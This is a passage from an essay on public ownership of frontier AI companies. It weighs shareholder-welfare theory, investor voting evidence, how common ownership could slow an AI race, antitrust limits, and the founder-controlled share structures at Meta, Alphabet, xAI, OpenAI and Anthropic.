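All of this assumes that people vote based on their own finances and safety. They may also care about the 34 million. People have long argued about whether a company should act on such feelings, and the best-known answer is that it should not.

Milton Friedman, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in the New York Times Magazine in 1970 that managers should make as much money as they can for the owners, within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, a manager who spends more on a good cause than law and custom require is in effect taxing shareholders without having been elected to do so. Owners who care about the cause can give to it from their own dividends. Friedman saw shareholder campaigns in much the same way, as an attempt by some owners to make the others pay for causes they had not chosen.

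Hart and Zingales (2017) replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that this works only if the owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Suppose one of Kestle's ferries leaks oil into the harbour. A filter would cost the company $2,000, or $2 a share, while cleaning the beach afterwards would cost $20,000, or $50 for each of the 400 island households. If Kestle followed Friedman, it would skip the filter, pay out the extra $2 a share and let the islanders clean the beach if they minded. But any islander who cared about the beach would rather have the filter.

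Friedman's argument holds where the company has no such advantage. Kestle is no better than its owners at giving to famine relief, so it may as well pay the dividend and let them choose. But many harms from AI look more like the oil. A developer can spend a modest sum training a model to refuse to write malware, while a shareholder can't use an extra $200 to undo a cyberattack on a hospital.

Hart and Zingales think companies and fund managers should do what their investors want, and one way to find out is to let investors vote on company policy. Voting partly answers Friedman's complaint, since the owners rather than the manager decide to spend the money, though the losing side still pays. In a 2019 talk on this argument, Zingales asked whether Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns, and whether Marathon Oil should stop burning off unwanted gas at its wells, even if it lowered the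 companies' value. In *The New Corporate Governance* (2022), Hart and Zingales pointed to shareholders pressing companies to do things that might reduce their market value. Such campaigns are hard to explain if investors want only money.

When ownership is spread widely, each owner gives up much less money by acting on this kind of conscience. In the earlier vote, where 34 million people lose $4,000 each, a citizen who isn't one of them gives up $147 by voting no. To vote that way, she need only value a million dollars of harm to strangers at about a tenth of a cent. An investor with 1% of the firms gives up $1 billion, and would have to value the same harm at more than $7,000. People don't add up strangers' losses like this, and they may never hear of the harm. But a citizen needs very little concern for others to vote against the decision, and that concern could extend to Swahili speakers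 too.

Hart and Zingales also described how a company with decent owners can end up ignoring them, which they called "amoral drift". A buyer who plans to remove the filter can offer the islanders slightly more than their shares are worth. Each household reasons that its one share won't decide the takeover, and sells. A public fund barred from selling its shares would prevent this, which is a second reason for Roemer's ban on selling.

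### What ordinary owners choose when someone asks them

Few savers have ever had a binding vote on how a fund uses their shares. The best evidence comes from Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the Dutch pension fund for shop workers, which had €20.8 billion in 2018. Its members earned about €21,700 a year on average, far below the top 1%. They had money at stake, because poor returns can lead the fund to cut pensions or raise contributions, and it hadn't raised pensions with inflation in eight of the ten years before the study.

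In June 2018, the fund invited 24,776 members to vote on whether it should add a fourth United Nations development goal, responsible consumption and production, to the three it already pressed companies on. The board promised in advance to follow the majority. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets report in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments* that 67.9% of those who voted wanted the fourth goal, 10.8% did not and 21.2% had no opinion. To check whether people were accepting whatever came first, the researchers asked half of them whether to add the goal and the other half whether to leave it out. The wording made no difference. The fund then raised the number of companies it talked to from 394 to 568.

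This is encouraging for supporters of public ownership, but only 1,669 people voted, or 6.7% of those invited. They were about eight years older than the average member, and somewhat more of them had voted for the Dutch green party than in the country as a whole. Many also didn't know what they might be giving up, since 43% of those who answered had no idea how the fourth goal would affect their returns. Among the 208 who said they expected it to lower returns, 58%, or about 120 people, still wanted it. That is the most direct evidence here on whether owners will accept lower returns for their principles, but it comes from a small group.

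*Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer vote at the same fund, in which members were shown the cost. Over three days, 49 randomly chosen members heard experts on several sides and then made recommendations to the board. By the end, 85% wanted more impact investing, meaning investments chosen to produce a measurable social or environmental benefit. No majority wanted the fund to sell more of its shares in companies they disliked. The proportion who backed sustainable investing mainly because it felt right fell from 35% to 9%, and the proportion who cared mainly about results rose from 21% to 44%.

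The board then invited 220,000 members to vote and told them that more impact investing could mean lower returns and higher risk. Of the 13,619 who voted (about 6%), 41.5% chose to raise impact investments from 1% of the fund to between 2% and 5%, and 13.2% chose to stop them. The rest wanted no change or didn't know. The board had promised to follow the most popular option, and committed to adding between €300 million and €1.2 billion to its impact investments.

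That 41.5% is probably a little high, because the researchers told 60% of the voters, chosen at random, that most of the 49 members or most of their fellow savers supported the increase. Those voters were about 7.5 percentage points more likely to support it. Without that information, support might have been about 37%, still far more than the share who wanted to stop. The sacrifice was also modest. If impact investments earned five percentage points a year less than the rest, moving another 4% of the fund into them would cost a member with €10,000 of savings €20 a year.

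### Voting choice

American savers have had a weaker form of the same power since the early 2020s. Under voting choice programs, an investor in an index fund picks a voting policy from a short menu, and the fund manager votes her part of the shares accordingly. She doesn't vote on individual questions.

Vanguard, which belongs to its own funds, offered investors five voting policies for the 2025 shareholder meeting season. Vanguard (2025) reported that more than 82,000 investors picked one, over twice as many as the year before. They held nearly $9 billion of the $264 billion in eligible assets, or about 3.4%. Vanguard also reported that participation was on track to exceed 10% among clients who hold the funds directly with the company. In 2026 it opened the program to about 22 million investors.

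No voting policy attracted more than 35% of the investors who chose one. The policy favouring environmental and social proposals was picked by 28% of women and 16% of men, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice*, while 14% of women and 26% of men picked a policy that avoids such proposals. Among younger investors, the environmental and social policy was by far the most popular.

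BlackRock, the other large index fund manager, runs a larger scheme, which started with pension funds and other institutions. By BlackRock's count, investors holding $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion eligible, or 23%, were using it in June 2026. When BlackRock let more than three million ordinary investors in its main S&P 500 fund join in 2024, the figures were $598 billion of $2.6 trillion, also 23%. So the share of eligible money taking part hasn't risen as the scheme has grown. BlackRock follows its own policy when voting for everyone who doesn't choose, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock opens its biggest ETF to proxy voting choice*.

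Ordinary owners evidently don't all want the same thing, and most don't respond when asked. The Dutch members clearly favored social goals, while Vanguard's investors split several ways, perhaps because they are richer, or American, or because each policy they could choose covered thousands of votes. If American citizens voted their AI shares at the Dutch rate, more than 12 million people would take part, which is enough for a reliable count, but we couldn't be sure that the other 190 million agreed with them.

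### What the public wants from AI firms

Neither programme asked anyone about AI, so the evidence here comes from polls. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, polled about 3,000 adults. About 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. In a Pew Research Center report from the same year, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

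That autumn, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults. It found that 64% opposed building AI smarter than people, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. About 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute may have worded the questions to favor its position, but the results are consistent with Gallup's.

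Very few large investors in these companies behave as though they would vote with the 80%, so the gap between the public and the present owners is probably real. It is less clear how wide the gap would remain if people's own money were at stake, because these polls asked them as citizens and mentioned no personal cost. Owners who voted to delay a model would receive smaller payments, and some of the 80% would surely change their minds.

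### Would citizens just want the dividend?

The most serious objection to the first premise is that a fund people judge by its dividend will favor growth, like any other owner. The citizen would see the $147 arrive in her bank account, but the $400 of harm would come as a higher insurance premium or a job she didn't get, and she might never connect it to the vote. If she sees her gains but not her losses, she will choose as though the losses were smaller than they are, which lowers d′ in the equation and raises x.

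Fund managers would feel this too. Newspapers can easily compare this year's payment with last year's, but nobody publishes a yearly figure for harm avoided. Under the Sanders bill, a safety delay that took 10% off the value of every covered company would cut the payment by about $100 a person, and a politician could campaign on that cut.

The temptation for citizens to trade safety for profit is partly reduced because their yearly payment responds slowly to the firms' gains. If the firms made a one-off extra $100 billion, the public's half would be worth $50 billion more, and a 5% payout would add $2.5 billion a year, or about $7 a person. Even someone who looked only at her yearly payment would gain little by giving up safety for that amount. But if the extra profit came every year and investors valued it at twenty times its yearly amount, the payout would add about $147 a year per person,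 enough to restore the temptation.

Supporters can also say that the law need not tell the fund to maximise its returns, and the Sanders bill doesn't. Citizens also depend less on AI profits than a founder does, and the Dutch shop workers accepted a small risk of lower pensions. A fund could go further and pay everyone a fixed amount regardless of the companies' profits. Its owners would then have no reason to push for more growth than the fund needs to stay solvent. But they would also get nothing extra if the AI firms became enormously rich, and sharing in that wealth is many supporters' main reason for wanting to own them.

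## What changes when one fund owns all the rival firms

A frontier AI firm that skips a week of safety testing can release its model before its rivals do. Suppose it earns an extra $10 billion that way, and $8 billion of this comes from customers who would otherwise have paid another frontier firm. Someone who owns only this firm counts the whole $10 billion as a gain. A fund that owns the same fraction of every frontier firm counts only $2 billion, because the other $8 billion just moves from one of its firms to another. Economists call such a fund a common owner.

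Much of the pressure to hurry seems to come from rivals. Firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In September 2026, the leaders of the largest AI firms said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, *Who Can Say No?*, 2026).

### How much a firm counts its rivals' profits

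Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson, in *Common Ownership in America*, give the standard formula for this. They assume that managers try to raise their shareholders' total income from all the shares they own, and that managers listen to some shareholders more than others. In firm A, a shareholder's cash-flow share β<sub>A</sub> is the fraction of A's profit that belongs to her. Her control share γ<sub>A</sub> is the weight A's managers give to her interests. Firm A then behaves as though it were maximising its own profit plus κ times the profit of its rival B, where

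κ = Σ γ<sub>A</sub>β<sub>B</sub> / Σ γ<sub>A</sub>β<sub>A</sub>

and the sums run over all of A's shareholders. If κ is 0, A cares only about its own profit. If κ is 1, A treats a dollar earned by B as equal to a dollar of its own, as it would if the two had merged.

Suppose a fund owns half of firm A and half of firm B, and each firm's founder owns the other half. Every share has a vote, and each owner's control share equals their cash-flow share. For firm A, the fund adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the numerator, and A's founder adds nothing because she owns no part of B. Each of them adds 0.25 to the denominator, so κ is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. If the fund's shares have no votes, its control share is 0 and the founder's is 1. The numerator is then 0, so κ is 0, although the fund still collects half the profits of both firms.

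If the fund owns 5% of each firm and a different founder owns the other 95% of each, κ is about 0.003. But if the other 95% of each firm is split among 950 people who each own 0.1% of it and no shares in any other AI firm, κ is about 0.7, because the fund is by far the largest shareholder.

The second result depends heavily on the assumption that influence is proportional to shares. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, point out that research on corporate governance offers little guidance on how much influence to assign each shareholder. Assuming proportional influence, they found that the average κ between S&P 500 firms rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017. Taken literally, this implies that over 10% of those firms were shifting profits to other companies in 2017 to please their shared owners. Backus and colleagues find that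 implausible and suspect that managers don't fully act on their owners' interests. I think they are right, so I would treat 0.7 as an upper limit.

### What this does to a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

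Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s·e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and now runs an extra risk of ε when it does, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

s = μ/(en),

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

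Armstrong and colleagues suggested lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Common ownership would lower it too. A firm that puts a weight of κ on a rival's profit values the rival's success at κ instead of 0, so e = 1 − κ. With five firms and μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Weight on a rival's profit (κ) | No firm knows any firm's capability | Each firm knows only its own | Every firm knows them all |
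| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no common owner, or one without votes) | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 54% | 39% |

The zero is an artefact of assuming that enough precautions remove all risk. The differences between the columns could matter in practice. A fund with a director on every board would learn how far each firm had progressed, and if that knowledge spread, the firms would lose some of the safety they had gained from common ownership.

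*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which three labs choose how much computing power to use to make their AI more capable. In the model, labs that race take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three are held to a single research limit that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. A fund that controlled all three labs would want that limit even if it cared only about money, since a catastrophe would make its shares worthless.

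Gan adds up each month's danger into a total hazard, and a total of about 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. A racing lab delays another month only if that cuts the total by at least 0.083, while a joint owner would delay for a cut of 0.0025. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from each lab's hope of taking the market from the others. The rest comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it creates. If each lab put a weight of 0.5 on its rivals' profits, Gan's equations imply that it would delay for a cut of about 0.023, and the chance of catastrophe would be somewhat under a third.

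These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the joint limit lowers it to about 4%. If only one lab cuts research to the level a joint owner would choose, the other two slow only a little and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the joint limit achieves. Even full public control of OpenAI alone would therefore leave most of the race in place.

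Common ownership does less to prevent harms that don't threaten the AI firms' survival, such as a wave of scams or an attack on a hospital's computers. The fund would still earn its share of the $2 billion from skipping the week of testing. A fund that holds shares across the whole stock market has more reason to object, because it also owns parts of hospital companies, banks and insurers. If the scams cost those companies $3 billion, a fund with 5% of every company would lose $50 million overall, while a fund with 5% of only the AI firms would gain $100 million. An AI-only public fund would object only if its managers counted harm to citizens as well as returns.

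### Higher prices and fewer rivals

A common owner also has less reason to want low prices. If Anthropic cuts its prices to win customers from OpenAI, a fund that owns both loses money. Economists strongly disagree about whether such owners actually soften competition, a dispute that began over U.S. airlines.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, found that fares rose on routes where common ownership of the competing airlines increased. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argued that the 2017 paper's measure of common ownership also reflected the airlines' market shares, so they tested the two separately. The link to fares disappeared when they used real ownership data and kept market shares fixed at an earlier date, but it was strong when they used real market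 shares and made-up ownership data. They concluded that ownership was not the cause.

Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2022), in *A Refutation of "Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects"*, found a flaw in the test that froze market shares. If two airlines each had half of a route and one left, the test set the departed airline's share to zero but kept the other's at 50%, so the supposedly frozen measure changed whenever an airline entered or left a route. After they corrected this, the link between ownership and fares was stronger than in their original study. The correction looks sound to me, but it doesn't address another of Dennis and colleagues' findings, that the link was much weaker when they assumed shareholders lose control of a bankrupt airline. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half the quarters studied.

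Later results are mixed. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2025), a research group with many members from the finance industry, found no significant link between common ownership and higher prices in any of 52 industries. But *Shareholder overlap and drug market competition* (Smith, 2026) summarises research finding that common ownership of brand-name and generic drug makers significantly reduced the entry of cheap generics. An AI fund might similarly prefer that nobody launch a cheap rival to the firms it owns.

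*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar and Vives, 2025) found that airfares were lower where the three big index fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, held more of the airlines, and higher where other common owners did. This may be because index funds also own the companies that buy the tickets. A public fund that owned only AI firms would be more like the other common owners.

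*A Tale of Two Networks* (Ederer and Pellegrino, 2025) estimates that, if firms serve their common owners, common ownership added $1.1 trillion to American companies' profits in 2021 and cost consumers $2.4 trillion. The paper describes the evidence for that assumption as mixed.

Suppose common ownership of AI firms raised Americans' bills by $34 billion a year, or $100 a person. If the public owned half of the firms and received its full share of the extra profit, each person would get $50 back and still lose $50. A translator who uses the models all day would lose more. American regulators value a life saved at roughly $13 million, so cutting each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in 10,000 is worth about $1,300. The higher prices would therefore be worth paying if common ownership slowed the race and reduced that risk, but not if the fund used its influence to raise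 prices without changing how the firms test their models.

### Why the race continues

Index funds already own large parts of Google's parent company and Meta. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, even though Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude. The firms are still racing each other, which seems to count against the theory that shared ownership weakens competition.

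Google's stake in Anthropic is weak evidence either way. Google gets about 13 cents of each dollar Anthropic earns. If all five firms in the table put a weight of 0.134 on their rivals' profits, the chance of disaster would fall only from 80% to 77%, a change nobody could notice from outside. Amazon and Google also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they earn more when it trains larger models.

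The index funds are a better test, because a weight of 0.7 would cut the chance of disaster to 33% in the same model. The simplest explanation for their lack of effect is that they have little control. Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and a narrow majority at Anthropic through a special share, so an index fund has almost no control at either firm, however many shares it owns. Anthropic also listed too recently for index funds to have influenced it.

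Fund managers have little reason to pressure firms, even where they have votes. According to The Sling, a competition-policy site, the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst argue that index funds charge too little to profit from softer competition. For example, if a fund charges 0.03% a year and pressure on AI firms adds $1 billion to its holdings, its manager earns an extra $300,000 a year. ICI adds that a 4% rise in all air fares would barely change the return on an S&P 500 fund. That argument applies to prices, whereas a catastrophe would cause index funds heavy losses. But their managers may not think a catastrophe likely, or may expect a rival developer to cause one whatever the managers do.

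Firms outside the fund limit what any common owner can do. In a simulation with eight firms, Backus and colleagues found that common ownership more than tripled profits if all eight took part, but raised them by only about 70% if one firm stayed independent. In AI, the independent firms would include Chinese developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the need to stay ahead of China limits how far firms in democracies can slow down.

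Lack of control seems to me the best explanation, because it applies to the firms whose shares index funds have held longest. But no one can observe how fast the firms would have moved without common owners, and no such owner has yet had enough votes at several frontier firms to test the theory properly.

### What a fund could lawfully coordinate

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements on prices or output almost automatically, and judge most others by their overall effect on competition. They rarely accept good intentions as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. AI firms that agreed through a shared fund to delay their models for safety could expect courts to reject that defence too.

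The Clayton Act of 1914 also bars investors from buying shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts people who buy only to invest, as long as they do not use the shares to reduce competition. The act also bars one person from sitting on the boards of two large competitors, and the Justice Department applies this to investors who send a different representative to each board. The Sanders bill would give one commission representatives at every covered firm, so the bill would need to override that rule. The AI firms could still be sued under antitrust law, but the commission probably could not, since the Supreme Court held in 2004 that antitrust law does not cover the Postal Service, which is part of the federal government.

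Safety research and technical standards are the easiest things to coordinate. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends joint safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. As Gan notes, the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by their overall effects. A fund could therefore encourage shared tests for dangerous abilities or common reporting of incidents. It could also vote for the same testing rule at each firm without any agreement between the firms.

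Even separate votes could lead to a lawsuit, as a case about coal shows. In November 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shares in competing coal companies to cut output for the sake of the climate. Supporters of a public AI fund want it to limit computing power in much the same way. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in August 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit*, 2025). The managers deny coordinating and say coal output rose in the years in question (Claims Journal, 2026).

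Vanguard settled the case in February 2026 for $29.5 million (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Vanguard Settles on ESG*, 2026). Under the settlement terms in the Climate Litigation Database, Vanguard will not use share sales, or the threat of them, to make a company act. BlackRock and State Street were still fighting the case in April 2026.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, committing to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit the speed of AI development, and Gan reports that a law firm already sees possible antitrust trouble in the signatories' regular meetings. A fund that wanted every firm to use less computing power for research would be asking for much more than the companies agreed to in the accord, and would probably need Congress to permit it.

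## Who holds the votes at the frontier AI firms

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, can outvote the holders of all its publicly traded shares, which make up about 86% of the company. He owns nearly all of a separate class of shares that carry ten votes each and do not trade on the stock exchange. At most frontier AI firms, the founders kept the votes when they sold shares to the public. A public stake in these firms could therefore be worth a great deal of money without bringing any control.

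### How founders keep the votes

A company has a dual-class structure when it issues common shares with different numbers of votes. Of every 1,000 Meta shares, about 864 are Class A, with one vote each, and about 136 are Class B, with ten. The Class B shares therefore cast 1,360 of the 2,224 votes, or 61%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has the same two classes and a third, Class C, which has no votes and is used partly to pay staff. Each new Class C share slightly reduces the founders' portion of the profit but doesn't change their portion of the votes.

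xAI has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. SpaceX's earlier filings with the US communications regulator gave Musk about 42% of its stock and 79% of its votes, and the merger will have moved both figures somewhat. Microsoft, which trains its own models and owns about 27% of OpenAI, gives every share one vote and has no dominant shareholder. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI while owning 26% of it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

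| Firm | Who has the most votes | Share of the stock | Share of the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Its seven co-founders | A little under 10% | About 56%, but a trust fills four of seven board seats |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 6% | About 52% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 14% | About 61% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | About 42% | About 79% |
| Microsoft | Vanguard's funds | About 9% | About 9% |
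| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints the whole board |

The figures for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft come from their 2025 filings to shareholders and tend to change by a percentage point or two a year.

Structures like these used to be unusual. In 2025, 41% of the companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with an average of about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

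### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 is the clearest case of public shareholders without public control. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of common stock, only two of which have any claim on profit. Some matters, including the election of three of the seven directors, go to a vote of shareholders generally (the "general vote" in the table).

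| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
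| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Investors in Anthropic's public offering bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic 2026), paying about $94 billion. They got about 6% of the company's roughly 18 billion shares, and between 4% and 5% of the general vote. Anthropic had warned in its filing that their votes would generally not change the result.

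Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports. Those shares are worth about $20 billion at the offer price but make up only about 1.3% of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* had put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%. The co-founders' Class A shares add roughly six percentage points to the 50.1% of votes they hold through Class F.

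The co-founders' Class F voting power does not depend on how much stock they keep. A co-founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the group votes. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of Anthropic and cast just over half of the general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that they would not lose voting power if Anthropic sold more stock, either. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the old and new holders would divide the same 49.9% of the vote.

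Anthropic modeled its plan to give its co-founders 50.1% of the votes on Palantir, the data-analysis company, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Palantir's founders have a special class of stock that can raise their voting power to just under half of the total.

Public shareholders can decide a vote when most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share. Its votes then generally follow the split among Class A shares, so whichever side wins Class A wins the vote. Such open disagreement may be rare because the seven co-founders have worked together since 2021.

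Anthropic's business partners have no votes, but their contracts give them some power. Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and four other companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock alongside the public offering, and most of them also sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Zinner notes that their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on certain financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent, though nobody has shown that a supplier used those rights to press Anthropic on anything else. A public fund that held Class N stock would have no votes and no such contracts.

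### The trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of Anthropic's board. The trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the listing. The four trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote.

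The filing gives Anthropic's trustees no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes, so their influence comes from choosing directors and giving advice. A trustee who thought a new model was too dangerous to release would have to persuade the directors not to release it, or persuade her fellow trustees to replace some of them.

Under this arrangement, one empty board seat can remove the trust's majority. In early October 2026, only three of the trust's four seats were filled, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties, so while the seat was empty, Dario Amodei could decide any vote that split the two groups evenly.

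Other people can also change the trust. When Anthropic first described it in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such override in the October charter, which allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Loops inferred that the override must be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the listing documents that the co-founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

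If he is right, the votes of Anthropic's employees would decide a dispute between the co-founders and the trust, and public shareholders would have no say. Employees might well side with the co-founders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and restored him four days later after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. Anthropic's staff may be more attached to a safety mission than OpenAI's were, but they own a lot of stock, and the co-founders are their bosses.

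### How founder control ends

Class F disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. The co-founders are mostly in their thirties and forties, so this could take decades. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors by themselves, and the trust would still elect the other four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

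The board would also split into three groups of similar size, each serving three years, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. If the shareholders' three seats fell into different groups, a new majority of shareholders would need three annual meetings to fill them all. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it makes boards slow to respond to shareholders. Anthropic also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission gets hold of the trust's share, in which case the directors would still have to follow the provisions about the company's public purpose.

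### What half of each company would win

Under the Sanders bill, the public fund would get half of Meta's one-vote shares and half of its ten-vote shares, and so exactly half of the votes. Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 61% to about 30%, and everyone else's from 39% to about 20%. Zuckerberg and the other shareholders could tie with the fund if they all voted against it. But many small shareholders never vote, and under Delaware's usual rule the candidates with the most votes win, so the fund could almost certainly choose Meta's whole board.

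The fund would gain so much voting power only because of the bill's class-by-class rule for new shares. If Meta could pay the whole tax in one-vote shares, it would issue 1,000 of them for every 1,000 existing shares. The fund would still own half the company, but it would cast 1,000 of 3,224 votes, or 31%, and Zuckerberg would cast 42%.

The class-by-class rule does not fit Anthropic, because its Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and cannot be halved. If Congress or a court left Class F out, the fund would own half of the Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9%, so it would have 24.95% of the vote. The co-founders would have the 50.1% from Class F and about three points from their diluted Class A shares. They would still win every general vote, although the fund owned half of the company. Even if the fund could also convert all its Class N shares into voting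 shares, it would have only about 30%.

A court might instead read the rule literally and make Anthropic issue a second Class F share. The fund would then have half of the general vote, made up of half of the 50.1% and half of the 49.9%, and could probably fill the three seats decided by that vote. But the trust would still choose the other four directors. If the fund also received a share matching the trust's, each would have one vote for those four seats. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay until their successors are elected, so a tie would leave the trust's directors in place.

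The bill predates Class F by several months. Congress could close the gap by giving the fund half the votes on every question, including who fills the trust's seats. Otherwise, a half stake in Anthropic would give the public about $700 billion in stock but at most three of seven directors.

| Firm | Fund's votes with half of every class | Founders' votes then | Fund's votes with 5% of the stock, in one-vote shares |
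| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 50% | About 30% | About 2% |
| Alphabet | 50% | About 26% | About 4% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | 50% | About 40% | About 2% |
| Microsoft | 50% | No founder bloc | 5% |
| Anthropic, with no new Class F share | 25% | About 53% | About 3% |

### What 5% would win

A donated 5% stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars at any of these companies, but at most of them it would not change the outcome of any vote. If Meta issued enough new Class A shares to give a public fund 5% of the company, the fund would have 2.3% of the votes and Zuckerberg would have almost 60%. Anthropic's own fund has no votes now and would have about 3% if it held Class A shares.

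Owning 5% of Microsoft's stock would give the fund 5% of the votes and make it one of the largest shareholders, behind Vanguard and BlackRock. No shareholder could win a vote alone, but the fund's 5% would be enough to pass a proposal that had 48% of the other votes.

The source of the donated shares also matters. Meta's ten-vote shares generally become one-vote shares when their holder transfers them to someone else. If Zuckerberg gave a public fund 5% of Meta out of his own holding, the fund would get about 3% of the votes, but his share would fall from 61% to about 48% because of this conversion. He would still be by far the most powerful shareholder, but the others could outvote him for the first time. At Alphabet, a donation of new Class A shares would have a smaller effect, taking Page and Brin down to about half of the votes. Alphabet could easily avoid that by donating Class C shares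 instead, since a company that gives shares away voluntarily can choose the class.

If the aim is control, the power to appoint most of Anthropic's trustees would be much cheaper than 5% of its stock. The trust's share pays no dividend and elects four of seven directors. A public body that could appoint three of the five trustees would have more power over Anthropic than a fund with half of its Class A shares, at no cost to the other shareholders. The island council's special share in Kestle Ferries worked in the same way. Such a body would, however, pay citizens nothing.

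### The case for leaving control with founders and trustees

Ordinary shareholders can push a company to earn more money quickly, but founders with most of the votes can ignore them. In the earlier example, a firm gained $10 billion by skipping a week of safety testing. An investor with 5% of the firm would get $500 million, enough to pay for a large campaign against cautious directors. That investor could try to win over the index funds at Microsoft, but the campaign would be pointless at Anthropic as long as the co-founders disagreed with it.

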